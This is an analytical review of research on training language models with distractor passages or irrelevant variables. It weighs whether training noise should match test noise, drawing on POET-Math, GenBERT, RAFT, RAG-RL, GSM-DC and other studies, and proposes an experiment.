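Most experiments on distractor training compare a model trained on distractors with one that wasn't. In *Reasoning Like Program Executors*, Pi, Liu and colleagues (2022) also varied the number of distractors in the training examples. In one sentence of an appendix, they suggested that the amount of noise in training should be close to the amount in the eventual task. They based this suggestion on three scores.

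Pi and colleagues mainly ask whether a language model can learn to reason by imitating software that runs programs. In their method, POET (for "program executor"), a model receives a program and the data it runs on, and learns to output the result. They then fine-tune the model on questions about ordinary text. They see the program as analogous to the question, the data to the passage, and the result to the answer. Programs are also easy to generate in any quantity, whereas natural text that requires reasoning is hard to collect.

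### A calculator with unused variables

The hypothesis comes from the arithmetic version, POET-Math. In one example, the program is a + b and the data are a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4. The correct output is 3, and c and d are irrelevant. Pi and colleagues included such variables because passages are usually full of information that a given question doesn't need. An unused variable plays the same role as an irrelevant sentence, and the experimenter knows exactly how many unused variables each example contains.

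Each training example has an expression with up to three variables, joined by plus or minus signs, and a list of at most 30 variables with values between 0 and 1,000. Pi and colleagues generated 4 million examples at random and used them to continue pre-training BART-Large, a model that writes its output token by token and can therefore produce any number. This took 10,000 steps of 512 examples, or about 1.3 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned the model on DROP for up to 20,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 33 passes through DROP's training questions.

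The table shows scores on DROP's development set after fine-tuning. The last column gives the change in exact match from the row above.

| Training before DROP | EM | F1 | Change in EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BART-Large) | 66.2 | 69.2 | |
| Expressions without a variable list | 67.4 | 70.5 | +1.2 |
| List with 0 irrelevant variables | 71.5 | 74.5 | +4.1 |
| List with 10 irrelevant variables | 74.6 | 77.5 | +3.1 |
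| List with 30 irrelevant variables | 75.2 | 78.1 | +0.6 |

Practising on expressions such as 152.0 + 99.0 − 70.3, without a variable list, helped the model only a little. The largest improvement came from adding a list of the variables it needed, so that it had to look up their values. The first ten irrelevant variables then added 3.1 points (0.31 per variable), and the next twenty added 0.6 (0.03 per variable).

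Pi and colleagues note that DROP contains many long passages, so they hypothesize that the noise from irrelevant variables in pre-training "should be made closer" to the noise in the passages used for fine-tuning. This is the original form of the matching hypothesis. Pre-training here means continued pre-training on artificial examples, not a model's initial training on general text.

### Closer to DROP, or just noisier?

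The scores rise with each increase in training noise. The matching hypothesis predicts this order if DROP is at least as noisy as a list with 30 irrelevant variables. But the coverage hypothesis predicts it too, since more training noise should help on any test that is no noisier than the training. All three scores come from the same test, so separating the hypotheses would take either a test with a different noise level or a training level clearly noisier than DROP.

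Pi and colleagues stopped at 30 variables because a list that long nearly filled the model's input. If 100 variables is noisier than DROP, a lower score with 100 would have supported matching, and an equal or higher score would have supported coverage.

They also used the 726 addition and subtraction problems in SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, to test models already fine-tuned on DROP. POET-SQL, a version of their method that trains on database queries, raised BART-Large's score there from 12.4 to 33.5. But they don't report SVAMP scores for the POET-Math variants. Word problems are much shorter than DROP passages, so if the variant with no irrelevant variables had scored best on SVAMP, that would have been good evidence that noise levels should match.

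A simpler explanation needs neither hypothesis. When the list contains only needed variables, every number in it belongs in the calculation, and the model can mostly ignore the names except to get the signs right. A few unused variables make this shortcut fail. The model then learns little from additional ones, which would explain why the improvement shrinks so quickly. On this account, training needs some irrelevant variables, but their number doesn't have to match the test.

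Input length is another possible cause. Going from no irrelevant variables to 30 makes the list at least ten times as long, so the model also gets practice with numbers that appear far into the input. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) trained an earlier model, GenBERT, on short calculations. They worried that it would learn to calculate only with numbers at the beginning of the input, so they shifted the position labels of each example by a random amount. In a version of GenBERT trained only on calculations, the shift raised exact match on DROP from 61.5 to 63.8. This 2.3-point gain, achieved without adding distractors, is not much smaller than the 3.1-point gain from the first ten irrelevant variables in POET-Math.

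The score difference between 10 and 30 variables may not be real. It amounts to about 57 of DROP's 9,536 development questions. Pi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, but the table reports no spread, and repeating the fine-tuning doesn't capture variation between pre-training runs. When *Reflection of Thought* (2022) re-ran POET-SQL on DROP, exact match was 76.9 instead of the published 77.7. That gap of 0.8 is larger than the difference between 10 and 30 variables, though the comparison is rough because POET-SQL is a different model.

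Elsewhere, Pi and colleagues treat changes of this size as unimportant. When they replaced the keywords in POET-SQL's programs with rare tokens, exact match fell from 77.7 to 76.9, which they call a slight decrease. When they rewrote the databases as ordinary sentences, exact match fell to 76.5. They conclude that neither change had a significant effect. By that standard, 10 and 30 irrelevant variables did equally well.

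Rewriting the databases as sentences made them more like DROP passages but didn't help, although Pi and colleagues had thought it intuitive that more natural training data would work better because it is closer to the eventual task. Resemblance in other respects does seem to matter, since POET-SQL did poorly on DROP when the researchers removed all programs with mathematical operations from its training data. So we can't assume that making training data closer to the test will help in every respect, and the case for matching noise levels needs its own evidence.

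One argument for matching is that a model learns from its training data how much of an input is likely to be relevant. But every variant here was fine-tuned on DROP's own training questions, going through them about 33 times before the test, which should have taught it what to expect from DROP passages. The variants still differed by up to 3.7 points, depending on how many irrelevant variables they had seen in pre-training. I suspect that pre-training taught a skill, such as finding the right value by its name, more than an expectation about noise, though such an expectation could also survive fine-tuning.

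### How noisy is DROP?

Pi and colleagues infer DROP's noise level from the length of its passages rather than measuring it. Dua and colleagues published figures that allow a rough estimate. Some of the passages come from a search for any Wikipedia text with at least twenty numbers.

Suppose a passage has 20 numbers and a question needs two of them, so 18 numbers, or 90 percent, are irrelevant. In a POET-Math expression with two relevant variables and 10 irrelevant ones, 83 percent of the variables are irrelevant. With 30 irrelevant ones, the share is 94 percent. The training set with 10 irrelevant variables is closer to this passage by count, but the set with 30 is closer by share. The matching hypothesis therefore predicts that a different training set will work better depending on how one measures noise.

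Twenty is only a minimum, and Dua and colleagues don't say how many numbers the football and history passages contain, so DROP's typical noise level could be well above or below this estimate. If it lies between the two training levels, the result fits coverage slightly better than matching, because training with more noise than the test contains did no harm.

The highest noise level in training isn't entirely clear either. The main text describes a list of at most 30 variables in total, but the appendix describes 30 irrelevant ones. If list lengths varied up to a maximum, the noisiest training set would also have included many examples at lower noise levels, so its success would be weak evidence about training at one fixed level.

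### Noise in other synthetic training sets

Other researchers have trained models on artificial numerical problems with quite different amounts of irrelevant material before fine-tuning them on DROP. GenBERT is the most useful comparison because Geva and colleagues made two training sets and tested the resulting models on both long and short inputs.

The first set has a million bare calculations, such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21. Nearly every number in them is needed. The exception is percentage problems, which might list three shares adding up to 100 and require the share that is not the first. The second set has 2.5 million questions about passages of three to six artificial sentences. One passage describes a commander who recruited 1,949 Polish families in Spain and a householder who recruited 1,996 Japanese ones. One question about it requires the difference between those two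 numbers, so the other five numbers in the passage are irrelevant to that question.

The next table gives exact-match scores after fine-tuning on DROP. The models had no further training on AddSub, SOP and SEQ, which are sets of short word problems.

| Training before DROP | DROP | AddSub | SOP | SEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Calculations | 64.7 | 22.8 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
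| Passages | 64.4 | 10.4 | 21.5 | 12.1 |
| Both | 68.8 | 22.8 | 28.3 | 22.3 |

On short problems, the nearly noise-free calculations helped more than the passages did, as the matching hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts that the passages should help more on DROP, but the two did equally well there. Adding the passages to the calculations lowered the score by at most 0.7 points on any of the short sets and raised it by 4.1 on DROP. Practice with irrelevant numbers therefore did little or no harm on short inputs, at least when the model had clean practice too.

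But the two sets differ in far more than noise. The calculations are fewer, and they have decimals and dates but almost no language. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) also points out that Geva and colleagues designed the passages to resemble DROP, with the same two subjects (American football and history), similar vocabulary and numbers of similar size. The passages even have the same underlying structure as the word problems. That makes their poor results on short problems more surprising. Noise or length could be the reason, but this comparison can't show which.

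*Turning Tables* (Yoran, Talmor and Berant, 2021) generated 4.8 million questions from Wikipedia tables. One question is whether a football club's quarter-final or its replay had the higher attendance. The text gives both attendances, 34,178 and 33,861, and distractor facts from other rows, such as a fourth-round attendance of 9,789. The facts are in shuffled order. The average text has 4.4 needed facts and 5.0 distractor facts. It is 111 words long, about half the length of a DROP passage, and probably has a smaller share of irrelevant facts.

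This training raised the F1 of T5, another pre-trained model, by 7.6 points on DROP. POET-Math with 30 irrelevant variables raised BART-Large's F1 by 8.9 points. The difference is weak evidence about noise levels, because the two experiments used different models, and Yoran and colleagues trained 16 reasoning skills instead of just addition and subtraction.

The later paper *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) cites POET but uses distractors for a different purpose, to prevent shortcuts. If a passage mentions field goals by only one player, a model can ignore the player's name and still answer correctly. Trivedi and colleagues therefore break each real question into steps and build an artificial passage for it in which skipping a step gives a wrong answer.

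One of their questions asks how many touchdowns Edward threw in the first quarter. The passage includes Edward's touchdowns in other quarters and other players' touchdowns in the first quarter. It also contains the facts for a parallel question about Tom in the second quarter, which has a different answer. The structure of the question determines which distractors the passage needs, with no target for the overall noise level. Training on these questions improved models already trained on earlier synthetic data, including POET's, by up to 11 F1 points. Some of that gain may come from the variety of the questions, which cover about 900 patterns of reasoning, rather than from the distractors. Still, the result shows that a training set can work well without anyone tuning its noise to the test.

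In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi and colleagues deliberately trained on nearly clean problems and tested on noisy ones, rather than matching the noise levels. *Comprehensive Solution Program Centric Pretraining for Table-and-Text Hybrid Numerical Reasoning* (2023) is closer to POET-Math. It trains a model to distinguish the variables a calculation requires from irrelevant ones, and then to find evidence in financial tables and text. A noisier version of the training was best at getting the evidence into the top three results, with gains of 1.19 points on the development set and 1.07 on the test set, but the ordinary version was best for the top five on the test set.

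Yang and colleagues later varied training and test noise together on arithmetic problems, and training with the hardest distractors gave the best results. But they used a different kind of problem and did not repeat the POET-Math experiment.

### An experiment that could decide

A better version of the POET-Math experiment would use DROP's addition and subtraction questions, since these are the skills it trains. In the sample that Dua and colleagues analysed, subtraction questions made up 28.8 percent and addition questions 11.7 percent. The experiment could go like this:

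1. Pre-train copies of a model that accepts long inputs, with 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 irrelevant variables, and repeat each pre-training several times. Pad the shorter lists with text that has no numbers, so that all inputs have the same length, and put the needed variables at random positions.
2. Make three versions of the DROP passages: one cut down to the sentences a question needs, one left as it is, and one with extra sentences from similar passages. Check that the answers stay the same.
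3. Fine-tune one set of copies on the short passages and another on the full ones, to see whether the noise in fine-tuning overrides the noise in pre-training.
4. Test every copy on all three versions.

If matching is right, the copies trained with 0 or 3 irrelevant variables should do best on the short passages, and the best training level should rise with the noise of the test. If coverage is right, the copy trained with 100 should do at least as well as the others on every test. If irrelevant variables only prevent a shortcut, the copies trained with 3, 10, 30 and 100 should all do about equally well.

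It would take much less work to start by testing the original POET-Math variants on SVAMP. If the variant with 30 irrelevant variables also did best on those short problems, it would be hard to argue that it did best on DROP because DROP's passages are long.

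## Is it best to train on as many distracting passages as the test contains?

For questions about text, training on as many distracting passages as the test contains usually gives the best score or one close to it. Training on too many tends to lower the score by a few points, while training on too few can lower it by fifteen or more. In a 2025 experiment with reinforcement learning, training on a mixture of noise levels gave a better score than training at the test's noise level.

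### Zero to five added sentences

The simplest grid is in *Power in Numbers*, a preprint by Ariel Marcus. Marcus had GPT-3.5 write five sentences in the style of AddSent for every SQuAD question. For example, when the question was what Rudyard Kipling was a spokesman for, GPT-3.5 wrote in one sentence that Robert Frost was a spokesman for oranges. Marcus then fine-tuned six copies of ELECTRA-Small, a small pre-trained model, each on paragraphs with a different number of these sentences at the end, from zero to five.

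The copy trained on clean paragraphs had an F1 of 83.9 on clean tests and 29.3 on tests with one added sentence. The copy trained with one added sentence had the highest F1 on those tests, 84.2. Marcus identifies a best copy for two test conditions, and in both it is the one whose training matched the test.

But the copy trained with one sentence scored only 34.4 on tests with two. The copies trained with four or five scored above 75 on every test with zero to five sentences at the end. On clean paragraphs, they scored less than 9 points below the clean-trained copy. Strictly speaking, that loss contradicts the coverage hypothesis, but training with four or five would still be the safest choice for someone who doesn't know how many distractors to expect.

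The sharp drop from one distractor to two may be due more to their position than to their number. Like the system that Jia and Liang retrained, the copy trained with one distractor may have learned to ignore the last sentence, which would leave the other distractor in place when there are two. Maharana and Bansal's model, which had seen single distractors at random positions, did well with two. In Marcus's experiment, the copy trained with one distractor also scored 24.1 when a single distractor came at the start of the paragraph, lower than the copy trained on clean text.

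The copies trained with four or five distracting sentences scored above 70 when the test had two to five at the start, but below 40 when it had only one. Marcus couldn't explain this. One guess is that these copies had learned that distractors come at the end and in groups of similar sentences, and a single sentence at the start fits neither pattern.

Some of the added sentences are not strictly distractors. Marcus checked 100 errors by the clean-trained copy, and 29 came from sentences that kept some of the question's nouns. One of these compares committees in the Scottish Parliament to elephants, which competes with the paragraph's own comparison. All the results come from one small model, and Marcus reports no repeated training runs.

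### Grids with retrieved passages

Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) ran a much larger set of experiments in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a method for answering a question from many passages. One part of the network, the encoder, reads the question with each passage separately. Another part, the decoder, then writes the answer from all the encoded passages. The order of the passages makes no difference, so a model can't learn where the distractors are.

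The passages came from the top 100 search results for each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Akimoto and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it contained the answer and a separate model could find it there, and as irrelevant if it didn't contain the answer. For each setting, they trained three copies of T5-base with different random seeds and averaged the results.

The table shows exact match when there was one relevant passage in both training and test, and only the number of irrelevant passages changed.

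| Irrelevant passages in training | Natural Questions, test: 1 | 5 | 20 | TriviaQA, test: 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9 | 72.4 | 48.2 | 90.8 | 77.4 | 53.5 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 90.1 | 76.9 | 57.6 |
| 20 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 62.9 | 88.6 | 77.5 | 63.4 |

Training with as many irrelevant passages as the test contains gave the best score in four of the six columns. In the other two, it trailed the best score by 0.3 and 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Training with too few irrelevant passages was more harmful than training with too many. On tests with 20, training with one instead of 20 lowered scores by 15 points on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA. On tests with one, training with 20 instead of one lowered them by 4 and 2 points.

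Akimoto and colleagues mainly studied what they call context quality, the share of passages that are relevant. They fixed the total at 10, 25 or 60 passages and varied how many were relevant. They conclude that models overfit to the context quality they see in training, and do worse the more the quality at test differs from it.

The results on Natural Questions support this conclusion. When training and test have the same total number of passages, the matched cell has the best score in all nine columns, though some margins are only half a point. On TriviaQA, it has the best score in only 5 of 15 columns. In eight of the other ten, the best model was trained with a larger share of irrelevant passages than the test contained, and in two it was trained with a smaller share. The next table shows the TriviaQA results with ten passages in total.

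| Irrelevant passages in training, out of 10 | Test: 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 83.8 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 92.3 | 81.2 | 52.2 |
| 7 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 64.3 |
| 8 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 89.1 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 93.7 | 87.9 | 70.9 |

This grid looks more like coverage. Training with eight irrelevant passages gives the best score in four of the five columns, and training with nine is never more than 1.7 points behind the best. In the first column, every model got nearly everything right, so the differences mean little, but training on heavy noise clearly did no harm.

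The top row exaggerates how much noise matters, because these contexts differ in more than noise. A context with ten relevant passages repeats the answer at least ten times, so a model trained on such contexts might learn to choose whatever is repeated most. A comparison on Natural Questions suggests that something like this happens. On tests with 3 relevant and 57 irrelevant passages, a model trained with 3 relevant and 7 irrelevant passages scored 48.0, while one trained with 1 relevant and 9 irrelevant passages scored 70.3, close to the matched model's 74.8. The 22-point gain probably comes from having to find the answer in a single passage, since two more irrelevant passages can hardly account for it.

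Akimoto and colleagues also mixed contexts of different quality in one training set. On Natural Questions, training on a mixture of contexts with one, two or three relevant passages out of ten gave 68.3, 84.6 and 90.7 on the three tests, 1 to 2 points below the matched models. Its average across the three tests, 81.2, was the highest. The researchers take this as evidence that training has to match the whole distribution of noise levels, not just include every level. But two other mixtures averaged 81.1 and 81.0, and on TriviaQA the equivalent mixture (89.7) did worse than training on the noisiest contexts alone (90.6).

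### Sharper attention and a correction

Training on noisier contexts changed how the decoder spread its attention. Akimoto and colleagues tested models on ten passages, three of them relevant, and measured the total attention on the relevant ones. In the ninth of twelve layers, a model trained with three relevant passages out of ten put 47 percent of its attention on them, while a model trained with only one relevant passage out of ten put 56 percent. When the test had 57 irrelevant passages instead of seven, the shares fell to 11 and 22 percent, respectively. Equal attention to all passages would give 30 percent in the first test and 5 percent in the second.

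The calculation about diluted attention predicts this, since training on more distractors should widen the gap between relevant and irrelevant items. But in that calculation, a wider gap helped at every noise level. Akimoto and colleagues suggest that a model can become too selective and overlook some relevant passages when there are several. This may explain part of the harm from noisy training, but it doesn't explain the 3.6 points lost on Natural Questions tests with one relevant and one irrelevant passage, because those tests have no other relevant passage to overlook.

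To check that attention was a cause, they forced the model to give each irrelevant passage the same weight as a relevant one, a tenth of that weight, or none. With the weights fixed, the models trained at different noise levels performed more alike. Attention therefore explains some of the difference in their performance, though not necessarily all.

Their correction makes a trained model more or less selective without retraining it. If a_i is the total attention on passage i, the corrected total is

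w_i = a_i^(1/T) / Σ_j a_j^(1/T),

where T is a temperature. At T = 1 nothing changes. Suppose three passages have attention of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With T = 2 the totals become about 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, and with T = 0.5 they become 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. A higher temperature therefore imitates a model trained on cleaner contexts.

Akimoto and colleagues tested the correction on contexts with three relevant passages. It improved models whether their training had been noisier or cleaner than the test, and the best temperature was higher for models with noisier training. They chose the temperature by scoring seven candidates on half of the test questions, then evaluated the best one on the other half. The correction therefore needs labelled examples at the test's noise level, as matching does, but it takes much less compute than training another model.

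### How many documents should a training example have?

Results are less regular for decoder-only models such as Llama, which read all the passages as one long text. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents. Each training example had a "golden" document containing the answer, some distractor documents, and a worked answer that quoted the golden document.

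They varied the number of distractors in training and tested each model with the top three search results. Training with three documents, to match the test, worked best only on TriviaQA. Four documents worked best on Natural Questions and two on HotpotQA. Training on the golden document alone often did worse than training with distractors. They also varied the number of test documents and found that training with distractors made performance more stable as that number changed.

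The numbers of distractors in training and at test are only roughly comparable. The top three search results don't always include the golden document, so a test input can have two or three distractors. A HotpotQA question can also need more than one golden document, which makes "two documents" ambiguous for that dataset. Zhang and colleagues used four distractors in their final method, more than the best number for any of the three datasets.

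Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with matching. Every test input had the golden document and four distractors, but some training examples had only distractors. Depending on the dataset, the best share of training examples with the golden document was 40, 60 or 100 percent. If training should resemble the test, the best share should have been 100 percent for every dataset. Examples without the golden document probably help by making the model memorize the answers, which is useful here because the test questions are about the same collection of documents.

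### Training on a mixture of passages

A model could also learn to rely on a passage when it is relevant and on its own memory when it isn't. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to do this, using about 1,000 examples from Natural Questions and 400 to 500 from each of two datasets of multi-step reasoning questions, 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA. They trained one version without passages, another with the top Google result for each question, and a third with either the top result, a low-ranked one or a random passage from a different question, each equally likely.

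The table gives exact match for Natural Questions and StrategyQA and F1 for 2WikiMQA, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset and test passage | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions, low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Natural Questions, random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
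| 2WikiMQA, top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA, low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMQA, random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| StrategyQA, random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

When the test used top results, training on top results was best only on Natural Questions, by 0.6 points, which is about the variation between runs. Training on the mixture did about as well on these tests and averaged 3.2 points higher when the test used random passages. Noisier training therefore barely hurt performance on the cleaner test. No model in the grid was trained only on random passages, so the results don't show whether matching would have been better on the noisiest test.

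With random passages, training on the mixture roughly restored the scores of a model trained and tested without any passages: 34.1 on Natural Questions, 42.2 on 2WikiMQA and 69.8 on StrategyQA. This is about the best result one could expect, since a random passage contains nothing useful.

The benefit also carried over to one of two new datasets. After training on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA together, the mixture version scored 43.6 with random passages, compared with 38.4 for the version trained on top results, on Bamboogle, a set of about 120 multi-step questions. The two versions scored about the same on Fermi, a set of estimation questions.

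Yoran and colleagues found that matching the test didn't work for solved examples in the prompt either. Across the five datasets, Llama-2 13B scored on average more than 2 points lower when its solved examples included top search results than when they had no passages, even though the question it had to answer came with a top result. The researchers think that such examples lead the model to use passages too readily.

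### Schedules of distractor counts

The experiments above give each model a fixed noise level or a random mixture. Training can also start with few distractors and add more later, which is called curriculum learning. *RAG-RL* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) compared three such schedules when training Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on multi-step questions. The model earns reward for answering correctly, citing the relevant passages and keeping to the required format, and loses reward for each wrong citation.

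A difficulty level l sets the number of distractors. A question with j relevant passages gets l + 2 − j distractors, or none if that number is negative, up to as many as the dataset supplies. At level 1, a question with two relevant passages has one distractor. The highest level was 10 for HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA and 20 for MuSiQue. The schedules were:

- "Max" uses the highest level throughout, the difficulty the researchers expected at test.
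- "Linear" goes through all the levels in order, with the same number of examples at each.
- "Min-max" uses level 1 for the first half of training and the highest level for the second half.

Huang and colleagues tested each model with up to 18 distractors per question and again with only the relevant passages. The scores below are joint F1, the harmonic mean of F1 for answers and F1 for citations. Each schedule used 5,000 examples per dataset.

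| | With distractors: HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMQA | Relevant passages only: HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.6 | 25.6 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 48.2 | 61.4 |
| Max | 69.8 | 46.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Linear | 73.3 | 51.1 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Min-max | 74.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 77.6 |

The max schedule matches the tests that include distractors, but it came last among the trained models on all three datasets. It also came last on the tests with only relevant passages, where the coverage hypothesis predicts it will do at least as well as the others. These results contradict both hypotheses in their simple form. Part of the gap comes from citations, but min-max also beat max on answers alone, by 3 to 6 points on the tests with distractors.

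The mixture of training examples mattered much more than their order. On MuSiQue with distractors, the linear schedule scored 51.1 whether its examples were in order or shuffled.

Huang and colleagues think that examples with few distractors teach the model to cite sources, since it doesn't also have to search for them. The reward for citations did rise faster under min-max. The max schedule was still 8 points behind on MuSiQue with distractors after the team increased the training set to 19,900 examples, which suggests that min-max does more than speed up early learning.

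The benefit also doesn't seem to come from easier questions. The researchers trained another model at the highest level using only questions the untrained model could answer, and it scored 47.0 on MuSiQue with distractors, hardly better than the max schedule.

A min-max model trained with a reward for format alone still reached an answer F1 of 58.0 on MuSiQue when it was given only the relevant passages, compared with 54.6 for the max model trained with all the rewards. So some of the difference between schedules may have little to do with learning to tell relevant passages from distractors. The paper also doesn't report variation between training runs, and it includes no model trained only at level 1, so the nearly clean test has no matched model for comparison.

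### Newer training sets and longer inputs

Some newer training methods set the noise level by design, without measuring the noise at test. *DACL-RAG* (2025) rewrites documents to create several levels of difficulty and trains from easy to hard. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) trains a model to summarize search results, and says that both the kind and the amount of training noise need precise calibration. But its rule for how much false information to add depends only on the training example, not on the search results the model will see in use. If a question has N documents with evidence, the method gives each one a factual error with probability 1/(N + 1), which alters fewer than one document per question on average.

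For very long inputs, the number of distractors in training may not need to match the test exactly. In most of the tests by Gao and colleagues, the first 10 percent of hard distractors caused a disproportionate share of the harm, so a training set with 10 percent might teach nearly as much as one with 50 percent. They didn't train any models, so this is a guess. *LongTraceRL* (2026) puts more weight on the kind of distractor than on the number. It replaces the easy distractors used in earlier work with distractors in several tiers of difficulty, taken from a search agent's records.

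Training at the heaviest expected noise also takes more compute, because it means training on the longest expected inputs. *LoongRL* (2025) avoids the compute needed for reinforcement learning on 128,000-token inputs by training on inputs of about 16,000 tokens that contain many distractors. It also includes 5,000 short mathematics problems to preserve the model's reasoning on short inputs. The paper reports that the skills carry over to longer inputs, which would mean that training can work with less irrelevant text than the test contains. Without a model trained at the full length for comparison, however, we can't tell how much a closer match would have helped.

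## Does matching hold for arithmetic and relational reasoning?

In arithmetic, models trained with heavy noise did at least as well as models whose training noise matched the test. The most complete arithmetic experiment trained copies of one model at several noise levels, and the copy trained with the most distractors scored best at every level of test noise. The results are less consistent for family relationships and competition mathematics, where some models did much worse when tested without the extra text they had trained with.

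### Grading the reasoning in GSM-DC

The arithmetic experiment uses GSM-DC, the problems about markets on campuses that Yang and colleagues generate from graphs of quantities. The graphs have no loops, so a program can always list each quantity after the ones it depends on and write out the correct solution. The program can also add distractors without changing the answer, because the solution never depends on them.

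All the arithmetic is modulo 5, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 5 counts. The answer to the problem about Meat Markets is therefore 1 instead of 16. This keeps the numbers small, but a model that guesses will be right one time in five. Yang and colleagues therefore focus on two scores for the reasoning:

- Step accuracy is the share of solutions in which every equation is correct and uses only quantities that the solution has already defined.
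- Path accuracy is the share of solutions that include every quantity they need and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong.

Under both scores, a solution that calculates the number of Seafood Supermarkets but never uses it counts as a failure, even if its final answer is right.

Yang and colleagues first tested six models without training them, giving each five solved examples. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. Newer models have since replaced all six. Some errors were unrelated to distractors. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini chose the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer modulo 5 is 4.

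The paper reports that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, m:

error ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, which would mean that distractors do more harm in longer problems. But an exponent of 0.49 can't fit the scores above. It would make the error 3.8 times as large with fifteen distractors as with one, while Grok's error rose from 57 to 81 percent, a factor of 1.4. That increase implies an exponent of about 0.13.

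### Training at each noise level

Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 30,000 problems of 2 to 15 steps. They compared training all the weights with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights made the model more robust, so they used that method for the other training experiments. They call it continued pre-training, but it is also fine-tuning, because the training problems are of the same kind as the test problems. The experiments therefore can't show how much noise pre-training should contain when a separate round of fine-tuning follows, as it did with POET-Math.

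They trained one copy on clean problems, one at each of the three noise levels, and one on a mixture of the three. The table shows step accuracy in percent on new problems with 2 to 15 steps. For the clean-trained copy, the paper gives only an average of 35.9 over the three noisy tests.

| Training | Test: clean | light | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | – | – | – |
| Light | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 60.6 |
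| Medium | 69.4 | 68.1 | 66.1 | 63.1 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 76.3 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 |

The matched copy scored highest only on the hard tests, although it practically tied for the highest score on the clean ones. The hard-trained copy beat the matched copy by 11 points on light tests and by 13 on medium tests. Each noisy test had 1,400 problems, so these gaps are too large to come from the choice of test problems. The hard-trained copy also did best on problems with 16 to 22 steps, which were longer than any in training. On these longer problems, it scored 22.7 percent on light tests and 18.4 percent on medium tests, while the matched copies scored 8.1 and 8.4 percent.

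This looks like good evidence for coverage, except that the light-trained copy scored 15 points below the clean-trained copy on clean problems, where coverage predicts no loss. Matching does predict a loss there, but it also predicts a larger one for the hard-trained copy, which lost nothing.

The light training set was also barely noisy. Problems with 3 to 10 steps had at most one distractor, and longer ones had none. Yet the light-trained copy did worse than the clean-trained one on clean problems with 16 to 22 steps (7.1 against 17.1 percent), and even on noisy problems of that length (6.9 against 13.2). Yang and colleagues don't explain this. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the light and medium runs may have done badly by chance. The training sets may also differ in some way other than noise.

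If so, the real advantage of hard noise is smaller than the gaps of 11 and 13 points. Comparing the clean-trained and hard-trained copies is safer, since neither has an unexplained loss. They did equally well on clean problems, but on noisy ones the hard-trained copy averaged 78.0 percent and the clean-trained copy 35.9 percent. Training on hard noise therefore did not lower this model's accuracy on clean problems, which counts against strict matching.

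### What else could explain the result

Hard problems are much longer than clean ones, so the hard-trained copy was also trained on longer inputs. In one published two-step example, the clean version has two statements and the hard version has sixteen, one for each of four kinds of market on each of four campuses.

Hard noise also covers a range of levels, so the model trained with many different numbers of distractors. This may have helped it handle problems with fewer distractors than any in its training data.

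Yang and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than variety, because training on the mixed set gave scores 4 to 6 points lower than training on the hard one. But the mixed set includes light and medium problems, and training on either of those alone gave poor results for unknown reasons. The same cause could have held back the model trained on the mixed set. In *RAG-RL*, by contrast, mixing easy and hard examples worked better than training at the highest difficulty throughout.

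The benefit of distractor training also fades quickly as problems get longer. On noisy problems with 16 steps, one more than in training, the mixed copy scored 33.3 percent and the clean-trained copy 22.0 percent. From 17 steps on, the two stayed within 4 points of each other, and at 22 steps both scored about 6 percent. The model may have learned to ignore distractors but still be unable to carry out such long solutions.

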